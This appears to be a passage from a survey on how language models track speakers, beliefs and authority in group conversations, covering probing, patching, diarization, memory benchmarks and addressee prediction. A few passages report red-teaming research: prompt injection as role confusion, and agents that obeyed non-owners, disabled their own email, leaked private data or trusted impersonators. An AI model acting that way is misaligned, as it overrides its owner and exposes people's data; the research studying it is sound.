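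A low score is also hard to interpret, because the tester may have looked in the wrong place. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict which of four directions GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would choose as they reasoned through small mazes. They used a separate technique to find the tokens at which the model's activations most favoured words about direction. When trained and tested on the same kind of token, simple probes for GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.80 at those tokens and 0.66 at random ones, while those for Qwen scored 0.50 and 0.35, with 0.25 expected by chance. The choice of layer mattered much less for GPT-OSS-20B, at least among the middle layers. In a meeting script, information about Femi's absence might be easiest to read at his name, at the end of the line about his call, or only once he asks his question.

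A probe can accurately read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Suppose the later layers respond only to the component of h along a direction u, while the probe reads a direction w perpendicular to u. Moving h along w then changes the probe's output but not the model's answer. The information might be a by-product of processing the words, or the model might use it to answer some other question.

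### Probing for the source of a text

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations follow its role tags. The five roles were system instructions, user messages, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and tool output.

Ordinary conversations would make poor training data for such a probe. User messages have a recognizable style as well as user tags, so the probe could learn the style instead of the tags. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer on passages of ordinary web text, with each passage placed in each of the five tags. Since the words were identical, the probes could distinguish the roles only by the tags' effect on the activations.

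The researchers first applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b on a conversation about gardening. When the tags were correct, the average probability the probe gave for text being reasoning was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the replies. This was a good sign, because the probe had never been trained on conversations. But when the researchers removed all the tags, the figure for the reasoning was still 83%, and when they put the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85%.

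The same thing happened with user messages. Ye and colleagues relabelled the users' text in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text still registered as 76 to 88% "user" on average, and never as more than 20% "tool". In these models, how a text sounds affects the activations much more than its tag does.

The probes were trained on web text, so conversational text might trigger them for reasons that have little to do with how the model treats it. Ye and colleagues partly address this by comparing the probe readings with behavior. Models were more likely to follow instructions planted in outside text when that text registered more strongly as coming from a trusted role. This makes it less likely that the readings merely reflect a fault in the probes, although they could still be a side effect of whatever makes the model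 comply. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish the roles better.

The result suggests that a meeting assistant that receives its transcript through a tool may represent Ruth's words as a user's request, even though she was talking to Owen. However, these probes distinguish types of source, not individual speakers. Testing whether the activations distinguish Ruth from Owen would require new probes, trained on scripts in which each of them says the same words.

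### Speaker identity and the sound of a voice

Models that take in audio have another source of confusion, because a person's identity is correlated with the sound of their voice. Shen and colleagues studied this in wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model from 2020. An ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound, such as a particular vowel, with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, and the speaker probe could be relying on pitch and other acoustic features, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that speaker identity takes up more of the activations.

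They therefore reversed the direction and built what they call an encoding probe. Instead of predicting the speaker from the activations, it predicts the activations from a list of features, including acoustics (such as pitch), speech sounds, speaker identity, grammar and vocabulary. Its error is the unexplained variance,

UV = SS_res / SS_tot,

where SS_res is the sum of the squared errors and SS_tot measures how much the activations vary in total. A value of 0 means that the features predict the activations perfectly. The researchers then removed one group of features at a time and trained the probe again. If removing speaker identity raises the UV from, say, 0.60 to 0.62, speaker identity explains 2% of the variance that the other features do not.

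At every layer of the basic model, and of a version trained further to transcribe speech, removing acoustics or speech sounds raised the error more than removing speaker identity did. But in the upper layers of a version trained to recognise speakers, speaker identity explained almost everything, and removing acoustics or speech sounds made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from those layers to some extent, which shows that information can be easy to read even when it makes up very little of what the activations hold.

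The basic model may still track who is speaking, even though speaker identity contributes little to the result. Pitch and the other acoustic features already contain much of the information that distinguishes speakers, and the method counts only what speaker identity adds to them. Similarly, if a probe shows that a meeting assistant can tell Owen from Dalia, the assistant may just be telling a low voice from a high one. A tester could check this with recordings of two people who sound alike, or of Owen on a bad phone line. Shen and colleagues used recordings of people reading audiobooks, which are much cleaner than a meeting where people interrupt each other. Their method also measures only associations, so it can't show what the model uses.

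### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a piece of information to make a prediction. The researcher runs the model on two versions of a text, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) contrasts this with probing, which shows only that the information is present.

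In the clinic example, a tester could ask the model what date Femi has in mind when he comes back. In version A he was out when the date changed, so the right answer is the 14th. In version B he stayed, so the right answer is the 18th. The tester runs version B but replaces the activations at one layer, on the line about his phone, with those from version A. If the answer changes from the 18th to the 14th, those activations contain something the model uses to work out what Femi believes. If the answer stays the same, the information may be in another layer or may already have reached other tokens.

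Patching often has only a partial effect, so researchers measure how far the model's preference moves. Let D be the log of the probability of "14th" minus the log of the probability of "18th". Then

effect = (D_patched − D_B) / (D_A − D_B),

where D_A and D_B come from the two ordinary runs. Suppose D is 4 in version A, −4 in version B, and 2 in version B after patching. The effect is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch has moved the model three quarters of the way to the other answer.

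### How three models track beliefs in short stories

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used patching to work out how models answer questions about what a character believes. They tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, all of which have downloadable weights. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and Carla fills another with coffee. The researchers then ask the model what Bob or Carla believes a container holds. If neither character can see what the other is doing, the right answer for Bob is "beer" for his own container and "unknown" for Carla's.

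The explanation relies on a pattern called a lookback, in which the model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits next to information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the model needs the payload, the pointer helps form a query vector and the address helps form a key vector. Because these vectors match, the later token attends strongly to the earlier token that holds the payload and retrieves it.

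In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the process for Carla's coffee goes roughly as follows:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character and coffee is the second drink. For characters and containers, these marks are in the activations at layers 20 to 34.
2. The model copies the marks for Carla and her container to the token "coffee", which also holds the mark for the second drink. This binds the three together, and the marks are there at layers 33 to 38.
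3. When the question asks about Carla and her container, the model copies their marks to the last token of the input. These match the marks at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
4. The last token holds "second drink" from about layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to find the word "coffee" itself. This is the answer lookback.

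The best evidence comes from a patching experiment with two stories. In the original story, the right answer was coffee, the second drink. The researchers wrote another version with new drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order, so that the right answer was tea, the first drink. They then copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the original. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activations there contained the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original. These activations must have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

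Other stories included a sentence about whether one character could see the other, for example "Bob can observe Carla's actions". If Bob can see Carla, he also knows about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which he couldn't see her, where the model answered "unknown", and copied in activations from a version in which he could. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer to "coffee" at layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and the tokens after it worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both places were patched together. A lookback would produce this pattern, because replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. The researchers call it the visibility lookback. It seems to retrieve the mark for the character who is seen, but this can't be confirmed from stories with only two characters.

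These results are good evidence that the three models tracked who knew what in the stories rather than just repeating the latest drink. But the mechanism may not be specific to beliefs. Matching a person to a container and a drink is much like matching a key to a value in a program, which fits Sahin and colleagues' suggestion that models may handle beliefs with general methods.

Short stories about two characters are also far simpler than meetings. Each character acts once and nothing changes afterwards, whereas Ruth speaks many times and replaces one date with another. "First" and "second" are enough to tell two characters apart, but such labels may not distinguish a dozen people who keep interrupting one another. The stories also state who can see whom, but a model would have to infer Femi's ignorance from a phone call and the time he came back. The researchers patched only cases the model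 had answered correctly, so the experiments show how it succeeds but not why it sometimes fails.

### What internal access adds to behavioral tests

A matched pair can show that an assistant answers Femi with the same "Yes" whether or not he heard the change, but not why. Ye and colleagues point out that when a model's output doesn't change with a role, the model may have failed to register the role, or may have registered it and not acted on it. The same is true of Femi's absence. If a well-controlled probe can read his absence from the activations, the model registered it, and the developer should look at the assistant's instructions or training. If the probe finds nothing at any likely layer or token, the assistant may have missed that he left, and a clearer log of who comes and goes might help.

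Internal tests can also expose a shortcut before it causes errors. Li and colleagues trained transformers to work out the final order of objects after a series of shuffles, and found that the models learned one of two methods. One method combines neighbouring shuffles into larger and larger groups until it has the result. The other starts with a shortcut, working out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd. With five objects, this shortcut rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders without tracking any single object. The model then combines shuffles to choose among the rest, but seems to have trouble doing so reliably. How well the models did on long sequences sometimes depended heavily on which method they had learned. Probes and patching distinguished the two methods by the layers at which different information appeared and by which tokens affected the answer. A meeting assistant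 could similarly do well in short meetings by using a shortcut that fails in long ones.

These methods all require access to the model's internals. Companies that keep their models closed normally let outsiders send in text and get text back, sometimes with probabilities for a few likely tokens, so outsiders can't read attention weights, train a probe on activations or patch them. The company could run such tests on an outside tester's behalf. Even with open weights, the largest models need expensive hardware. Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct through a remote research service that gives access to a model's activations.

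Findings from inside an open model may not hold for a closed one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models given the same task could learn either of the two methods, depending a good deal on chance. Someone choosing a closed assistant for the clinic would learn more by giving that assistant both versions of Femi's phone call and comparing the replies than by studying an open model.

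## Keeping track of who said what

If an assistant remembers the remark "We can check those by the 12th" but not who made it, it can't tell Ruth to follow up with Dalia about the backups. To attribute the remark, a typical system has to separate the voices in the recording, identify Dalia's, store the remark with her name, and find it again when somebody asks. Each step relies on the one before, so an early mistake can make the answer wrong even if the later steps work. In a written group chat, every message arrives with its author's name, so only the last two steps remain.

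### From voices to names

Engineers call the first step diarization. It produces temporary labels such as "Speaker 2", and the usual measure of its mistakes is

diarization error rate = (missed speech + silence or noise marked as speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) / total speech,

with everything in seconds.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports that error rates for speaker labels varied widely across seven public meetings in American cities. The rate was 6.8% or less in the council-style meetings, but 17 to 22% in one city's committee sessions, which had noisier audio and more people talking at once. The research assistants who checked the labels started from the software's own draft, so they may have missed some of its mistakes.

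In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested commercial and academic systems on 129 office meetings, each recorded by one device in the room. About 30% of the speech overlapped. Diarization error ranged from 18% to 44%, partly because the scoring was stricter and partly because several products assign each word to only one speaker, so they can't show two people talking at once.

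A temporary label for each speaker is enough for one meeting. But to remember next month what Dalia promised today, an assistant also has to recognise her voice when it hears it again, usually by comparing it with a stored voiceprint. To measure this, Vispute and colleagues counted the wrong, missing and added words under each speaker as a share of all the words spoken. They first matched labels to people separately for each meeting, then used a single matching for all 129 meetings. The error rose from 47% to 61% for OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize, and from 34% to 36% for ElevenLabs. Much of the error comes from misheard words (ElevenLabs got about 30% of the words wrong even ignoring who spoke), so the increase is more informative than the totals. The systems identified between 14 and 75 speakers in recordings of 12 people, and as many as 124 when the researchers added background noise.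 The researchers' company makes one of the tested systems, which is a reason for caution about that system's good ranking but hardly affects these figures for its competitors.

If the software splits Dalia into two people, a search for her promises finds only some of them. If it merges her with Owen, the search returns his as well.

Overlapping speech seems to be especially harmful when software tracks speakers across meetings. In a smaller test on 20 meetings, Vispute and colleagues kept the overlapping speech in the transcripts but varied whether the software also used it to recognise voices. The error within single meetings was about 43% either way. When speakers were matched once across all the meetings, the error was 41% if the software ignored the overlaps and 68% if it used them. Owen talking over Dalia for a few seconds may do little damage to today's transcript but still make her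 harder to recognise in later meetings.

### Where a wrong label ends up

In one example from *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of meeting software, Yuki says "Already doing it" and the transcript attributes the line to an unknown speaker. Name errors in the transcript then led to tasks being listed under the wrong person in the action items. A reader couldn't tell from the list alone, because a task with the wrong owner looks like any other task.

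Later steps can sometimes make up for these errors. The software in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* identified about 91% of speakers' roles correctly, even in the city with the worst diarization, because it took a majority vote over several clips of each speaker. Voting works for roles because they stay the same throughout a meeting. It couldn't correct a wrong label on Dalia's offer to check the backups, because she makes that offer only once.

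These mistakes are also hard for software to find afterwards. According to *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025), speaker errors are often obvious to a person but impossible for an algorithm to classify reliably from the transcript alone. Dalia would notice that Femi had not offered to check her backups, so it makes sense to send action items to the people they name before anyone relies on them.

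Summaries add errors of their own. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying these errors, has one category for swapped speakers and another for summaries that state a speaker's claim as fact. For example, "Owen said the supplier was ready" becomes "The supplier is ready". Readers of the summary can't tell that the claim came from Owen, who may have been mistaken.

### Storing a remark under the right person

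Long histories take a lot of compute to process and may not fit into a model's input. Many assistants therefore use a memory system. A model condenses the conversation into short notes, and a search later retrieves a few of them for the model that answers.

A note may need to name both the source of a statement and the person it concerns, a distinction made in *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026). In "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", Alice is the source and the statement concerns Bob. A system that records only Bob's name may report that he agreed, and one that files the note only under Alice may miss it when somebody asks about Bob.

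Owolabi (2026), in *SocialMemBench*, describes the second mistake as a common flaw of systems designed for a single user. As a test, Owolabi built a system that files each fact under the person it concerns. It scored 0.78 on attribution questions, while the existing systems scored 0.25 to 0.46. All of them used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, to answer, so the scores are weak evidence of what current assistants can do. The comparison is still good evidence that filing facts by person matters, though the test used invented chats.

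### A benchmark for group memory

*GroupMemBench* tests memory systems on 120,000 messages of simulated workplace chat, split equally among technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. For each message, a program chose the project, author and type, aiming for 20% new posts, 60% replies and 20% messages that carried something over from another project. GPT-5 then wrote the message in that author's style, taking recent messages into account. The program also made about a quarter of the replies disagree with something, put a mistake in about 5% of messages, and had the group reverse some of its decisions. Because the program recorded all this, the researchers knew who had said what and when a decision had changed.

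Every question comes from a particular member of the group, and the right answer can depend on who is asking, as with "Who do I need aligned on formatting rules?" The word "token", for example, may mean a piece of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs systems. People can also have incompatible preferences, so the same question about a preferred format has a different answer for each of them.

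A model wrote each question from a message containing the answer. A baseline system then searched the chat and tried to answer it. If the baseline succeeded, the model made the question harder and the baseline tried again. The researchers kept a question only once the baseline had failed.

They compared five memory systems against several search methods, including BM25, which is decades old and ranks messages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. GPT-5 answered the questions from whatever each one retrieved. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The averages also include questions about dates and questions that require combining several messages.

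| | Updated facts | Ambiguous terms | First-person questions | Answer not in the chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 40.8 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| Mem0 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 | 82.6 | 25.7 |
| MemGPT | 17.8 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 78.0 | 28.2 |
| A-Mem | 22.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 67.9 | 35.1 |
| HippoRAG | 27.1 | 30.2 | 42.9 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
| Hindsight | 17.8 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 77.1 | 46.0 |

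The best memory system, Hindsight, averaged 46.0%, only about three points more than BM25, which beat the other four memory systems. Hindsight also scored highest on ambiguous terms, at 37.7%, but HippoRAG scored highest on updated facts, at 27.1%.

The question about formatting rules shows how a memory system can lose an answer that plain search finds. A compliance officer had written that he needed Finance and Data Engineering to agree on the rules. BM25 returned his message word for word. Mem0 instead retrieved notes on other people's messages, which it had reduced to the name of the project phase. GPT-5 then guessed "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams". Hindsight had rewritten the officer's message too, but its note kept his name with his request and the two departments, and GPT-5 answered correctly.

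*GroupMemBench* blames two practices left over from systems built for one user: using a person's identity only to keep different users' data apart, and overwriting the older of two conflicting statements even if it came from somebody else. If Owen prefers the 14th and Dalia the 18th, a system that does this may keep only the preference stated last.

This is plausible, but the results support it only in part. Mem0 scored 4.7% on updated facts for the opposite reason, according to the same paper: it kept adding new statements next to obsolete ones. Hindsight also scored low on these facts, apparently because it merges notes in a way that preserves old decisions. A group's memory has to keep Owen's and Dalia's preferences separate and also record that the group has changed its decision from one date to another. Zheng and colleagues try to do both by keeping every original message and linking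 each updated note to the one it replaces. *GroupMemBench* does not include the direct test, which would be to change only the overwriting rule in one system and run it again.

The scores are also poor estimates of everyday accuracy, because the researchers removed every question the baseline could answer. Suppose a baseline answers 80 of 100 ordinary questions and testers keep the other 20. A memory system that answers all of those 80 correctly and 46% of the other 20 would score 46% on the test and about 89% in ordinary use. The real figure could be higher or lower, since nobody knows what share of ordinary questions the baseline would have answered. The ranking is more useful than the scores. Removing the questions that one search system could answer should, if anything, have put other simple search methods at a disadvantage, and BM25 still did well.

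Another possible objection is that GPT-4o-mini, an older model, wrote the memory systems' notes, while BM25 used the original messages. Zheng and colleagues ran the benchmark with newer models both writing the notes and answering the questions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BM25 scored 44.6%, Mem0, A-Mem and HippoRAG scored between 22% and 27%, and Zheng and colleagues' own system scored 47.9%. With GPT-5.6-luna, their system fell to 42.7% and BM25 came first with 46.2%. They didn't test Hindsight, but an outdated model was evidently not the main problem for the other three.

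### Television scripts and real group chats

Scores are much higher on *GroupChat-Bench* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) than on *GroupMemBench*. It uses five seasons each of *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office* as stand-ins for long group chats. Kim and colleagues first released it as DialSim, and the current version, from 2026, has results for Qwen3.5-35B, Gemma4-26B and GPT-OSS-20B. The best combination of model and memory system scored 78.9%, and BM25 scored between 56% and 70%. The questions are multiple-choice with five options, so random guessing would score 20%. That format probably explains much of the difference from *GroupMemBench*, together with Kim and colleagues' decision not to filter out questions a baseline could answer. Without the options, their own memory system scored 13 to 29 points lower.

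Models may have seen these scripts in training, so the researchers gave the characters new names. With no script, the models still scored 21 to 32%, slightly better than chance. Swapping names between characters, so that Joey's lines belonged to Monica, made any memory of the show misleading, but scores fell by only one to three points. The models were evidently relying mostly on the text they were given.

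The main difficulty differs between the two benchmarks. In *GroupMemBench*, most errors happened because the search never found the right message, and GPT-5 usually answered correctly when it did, except on ambiguous terms. Kim and colleagues gave their models only the scenes that contained the evidence, and accuracy was still just 77 to 86%. It rose to 91 to 97% when they added a checked list of the relationships between characters. Scores also fell as more people took part in the relevant scenes. Small models apparently have trouble working out how people are related even with the right text, which may be less of a problem for larger models.

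Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Assistant, Many Memories*, collected 50 real Chinese group chats, with about 80,000 messages in total, in which people had used an AI assistant. In one, a group planning a trip agrees to leave on May 1 and later moves the departure to April 30. The researchers asked direct questions about such facts and made requests that depend on them, such as writing a reminder about tickets.

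On direct questions about real chats, GPT-5.6-terra recovered 62% of the requested facts with a memory system called EverMemOS, 54% with BM25 keyword search and 57% with the whole history. But on the requests, where graders took off points for mistakes such as using the old date, EverMemOS scored lowest, at 0.25, compared with 0.37 for BM25 and 0.43 for the whole history. Some facts appeared in both kinds of task. For 21 to 27% of these, memory systems recalled the fact when asked directly but then failed to use it in a request, compared with 11 to 16% for models that had the whole history.

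GPT-5.6-terra had trouble with conflicting remarks even when it was given the whole history and didn't have to rely on a memory system. It recovered 69% of the facts when a question depended on one remark, and 38% when the question depended on conflicting remarks, which nearly always came from at least two people. Better storage would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Whose request counts

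An assistant that knows who made a request still has to decide whether to act on it. For example, the clinic's assistant can't follow both requests if Ruth tells it to confirm the 18th with the supplier and Femi, who still has the old date in mind, asks it to confirm the 14th.

Both requests normally arrive under the same user tag, so the input format doesn't help much. Developers can rank system instructions above user messages, but this doesn't rank one user above another. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow finer rankings, using 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority.

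Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on simulated staff with different levels of authority. The model saw all the requests at once and listed the ones it would accept. If A is the set it accepted and V the set it should have accepted, its score is

F₁ = 2|A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|).

A model that accepts the three requests it should, plus one it should refuse, scores 6/7, or about 0.86. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.973, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.969, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.744. Models carried out the accepted requests correctly less often when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 94.2% of the time when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted, and Qwen3.5-397B fell from 92.4% to 82.0%.

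The best models did well, but the test made the problem easier by stating everyone's authority. Real authority often depends on the subject. Ruth manages the clinic, but if Dalia says the backups aren't ready, an assistant shouldn't switch systems just because Ruth is more senior. Yang and colleagues warn against using a fixed ranking in practice and recommend explicit rules based on things like ownership and delegation.

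Sometimes a person in the conversation should have no authority over the agent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) considers agents that deal with others on a user's behalf, for instance by phoning a restaurant. If the clinic's assistant negotiates with the supplier, it should listen to the supplier's requests without treating them as orders, and still do what Ruth asks.

Agents have failed at this in practice. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks with their own email accounts, memory and access to a chat server. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, but other people could talk to it too, and twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents did most of what non-owners asked, even when it didn't help the owner, unless the request looked openly harmful. In one case a non-owner's request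 led an agent to disable its own email, which its owner then had to set up again. Some agents also passed on private information, and some fell for people impersonating an owner, though on other occasions they refused. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failures, so their cases don't show how common failures are.

A name on a message is weak evidence of authority, because people can choose their own display names. A confident tone is also weak evidence, but probes by Ye and colleagues suggest that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its role tag. For actions that matter, Yang and colleagues favour a check outside the model, such as a program that looks up whether the person's account has permission. In a spoken meeting, there may be only a voice label and no account to look up. If the software mislabels Femi's voice as Ruth's, the assistant may confirm the 14th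 with the supplier because the instruction appears to come from the manager.

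## Recognising who is addressed and who will speak next

An assistant can know that Ruth asked "Does that work for you?" without knowing that she was asking Owen. If it talks in the meeting, it also has to anticipate who will speak next, or it will talk over them. Tests of these abilities show that language models depend heavily on the earlier conversation and get surprisingly little from audio and video.

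### Three questions about one remark

Addressee detection is the task of identifying whom a remark is directed to. Turn-change prediction means predicting whether the speaker will change, and next-speaker prediction means predicting who will speak next.

When Owen says "It does", he is addressing Ruth, who asked the question, but Femi, who has just come back in, speaks next. A program that correctly identified Ruth as the addressee and assumed she would reply would be wrong about the next speaker. When Ruth says "The 14th, then", she is addressing everyone, but she carries on with "Owen, will you tell them?" If the transcript splits this into two utterances, the speaker does not change after the first.

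A recording shows who spoke next, but identifying the addressee can require judgement. *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (Mori, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a three-person discussion in Japanese about a trip to Tokyo. C looks at B and asks what they were supposed to do there. B looks at A and asks whether there was anything they were supposed to do. A looks at C and says "Shopping", which answers both questions. Two annotators decided that A was addressing C, and the third chose "everyone".

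Mori and colleagues therefore treat address as a matter of degree. Each of the two listeners gets a level between 0 and 1, and the two levels together form a point θ. Each label also has a point v: (1, 0) for the first listener alone, (0, 1) for the second, (1, 1) for everyone and (0, 0) for nobody. The probability that annotator j chooses label c is proportional to

exp(α_jc − λ_c ‖θ − v_c‖²),

where α_jc is how readily that annotator uses the label and λ_c is how quickly the label becomes less likely with distance. These levels predicted the next speaker better than a majority vote over the labels did. The connection is fairly loose either way. In their model based on the majority vote, a typical listener has about a 38% chance of speaking next when not addressed and 56% when addressed.

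### Ten recorded meetings

The most complete comparison of models and people on the three tasks is *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026). It uses the AMI corpus, which contains about 100 hours of meetings recorded with video and a headset microphone for each person, and transcribed by hand. In many of the meetings, four people play the members of a design team. The researchers chose ten meetings that show everyone's face clearly and contain 4,051 utterances in total.

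For each utterance, the language models received the speaker's label, the words and the conversation so far. Multimodal models also received the audio and a video clip. The researchers also trained four conventional classifiers on only a few features, such as whether the utterance contained "you", how long it was and who had spoken before.

The possible addressees were the four participants, "group" and "none". Models that were unsure who would speak next could name several people. The researchers scored next-speaker guesses only when the speaker changed, using F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of guessed names that were right, and recall R is the share of speaker changes for which the guesses included the right person. The table shows the results for all ten meetings. The simple baseline always answers "group" for the addressee, always predicts a change of speaker, and picks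 the next speaker at random from all four participants.

| | Addressee (accuracy, %) | Turn change (accuracy, %) | Next speaker (F₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 47.6 | 63.7 | 25.0 |
| Best trained classifier | 56.4 | 66.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (text only) | 52.3 | 66.4 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text, audio and video) | 55.7 | 68.3 | 47.7 |

The language models did no better at finding the addressee than the best classifier, which, unlike them, had been trained on other AMI meetings. Larger models were not consistently better, since Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-14B on all three tasks. A smaller multimodal model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, scored only 41.6% on turn changes and 13.7% on next speakers, probably because it kept predicting that the same person would continue.

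The language models' lead in predicting next speakers is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always named the three people who weren't speaking would get an F₁ of 50, with 100% recall and 33.3% precision. That beats all the trained classifiers and nearly equals Qwen3-14B. There is no sign that Qwen3-14B did this, but the baseline of 25 is too easy to beat. Fukuda and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which accepts only a single correct name. It is a better test for an assistant that has to decide whether Owen in particular is about to speak.

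### How well people do

Twelve people did the same tasks on 347 utterances from two of the meetings. They watched the video, which paused after each utterance so they could answer. They got the addressee right 66.6% of the time and the turn change right 75.0% of the time, and scored 60.1 on the next speaker. By the stricter measure, they named the right next speaker 47.2% of the time. On the same utterances, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.4% on addressees, 69.8% on turn changes and 57.7 on next speakers. The first two scores were significantly lower than people's. Qwen3-14B also did worse than people on addressees and turn changes, but better on next speakers.

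These scores probably underestimate what people can do in their own meetings. The twelve judges used English at work but were not native speakers. They watched strangers from a fixed camera angle, in segments of about five minutes, and the researchers told them to rely on their intuition. The judges also had to remember the earlier conversation, which the models had in writing.

In about 8.5% of utterances, one person's microphone picked up somebody else's voice, which sometimes revealed who would speak next. This could have helped the judges and any model with audio, but not Qwen3-14B. Gemini's next-speaker score was almost the same without audio, so it doesn't seem to have helped Gemini much.

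People do much worse from text alone. In *Next Speaker Prediction for Multi-Speaker Dialogue with Large Language Models*, Hilgert and Niehues gave eleven people 63 utterances from an AMI transcript, each with the 32 utterances up to that point. The participants named the next speaker correctly 30.9% of the time. Always naming the current speaker would have scored 32.1%, since this test also included cases where the same person carried on. The participants rarely agreed with one another (kappa 0.17). In Fukuda and colleagues' experiment, where people could see and hear the meeting, agreement about the next speaker was 0.48 on a similar scale. Transcripts evidently omit much of what lets people anticipate the next speaker.

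Some parts of a meeting are also harder than others. Fukuda and colleagues found that people and Gemini tended to do badly in the same minutes. People did somewhat worse when the speaker changed often or when everyone spoke about equally. However, these correlations were weak, between −0.23 and −0.39, and the two meetings lasted only 29 minutes in total.

### Removing and adding inputs

Fukuda and colleagues then tested which inputs the models relied on. They ran Qwen3-14B on all ten meetings but, because of cost, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro only on the 347 utterances that people had judged, so the two models' scores shouldn't be compared with each other. Each pair of numbers in the table is addressee accuracy followed by next-speaker F₁.

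| | Qwen3-14B, ten meetings | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 347 utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Usual inputs | 52.3 / 51.1 | 61.4 / 57.7 |
| No earlier conversation | 42.5 / 36.9 | 38.3 / 25.7 |
| Written gaze labels added | 55.0 / 67.7 | 64.1 / 62.6 |
| Automatic transcript | 51.2 / 51.1 | 59.9 / 60.9 |
| No audio | not applicable | 61.1 / 58.5 |
| No audio or video | not applicable | 59.6 / 64.8 |
| No written reasoning | 47.3 / 48.1 | not tested |

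Removing the earlier conversation lowered scores the most. For Qwen3-14B, even one or two earlier utterances helped a lot, and its scores for identifying addressees and next speakers kept rising until it had about 40. Its turn-change predictions were best with five, so they seem to depend mostly on what people have just said. Part of the drop in next-speaker scores may come from the scoring method. If a model without context more often predicts that the current speaker will continue, those predictions earn no points when somebody else speaks.

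The automatic transcript made little difference despite a word error rate of 24%. Many of the errors were missing fillers such as "um". But each person wore a separate microphone and the models still received the correct speaker labels, so this doesn't test an assistant that listens through one device on the table.

Annotators made the gaze labels by watching the video and recording whether the speaker was looking at a particular person, the table, the whiteboard or the slides. Adding these labels as text raised Qwen3-14B's next-speaker score from 51.1 to 67.7, well above what it could get by naming every other participant. At the clinic, a line such as "Ruth looks at Owen" would help a text model identify whom Ruth means by "you".

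Gemini could in principle see in the video where people were looking, but adding written gaze labels still raised its next-speaker score from 57.7 to 62.6. It scored 64.8 with both audio and video removed. If it had been using gaze from the video, the labels would have added little and removing the video should have lowered its score. The most likely explanation is that the model received the visual evidence, but this had little useful effect on its answers. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the extra input may even have made it harder for the model to reason about the conversation.

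This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Only about 220 of the 347 utterances were followed by a change of speaker, and the researchers don't report either of Gemini's improvements as statistically significant. Gemini also scored slightly lower with audio, video and gaze labels than with text alone, and nobody tested it with text and gaze labels but no video. It is also unclear at what stage the visual evidence was lost. Gemini may have been unable to make out people's eyes in a wide shot of the room, or it may have seen where they were looking without connecting this to the question. Asking it directly whom the speaker was looking at would help distinguish the two. Newer models may make better use of video.

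### Names and relationships

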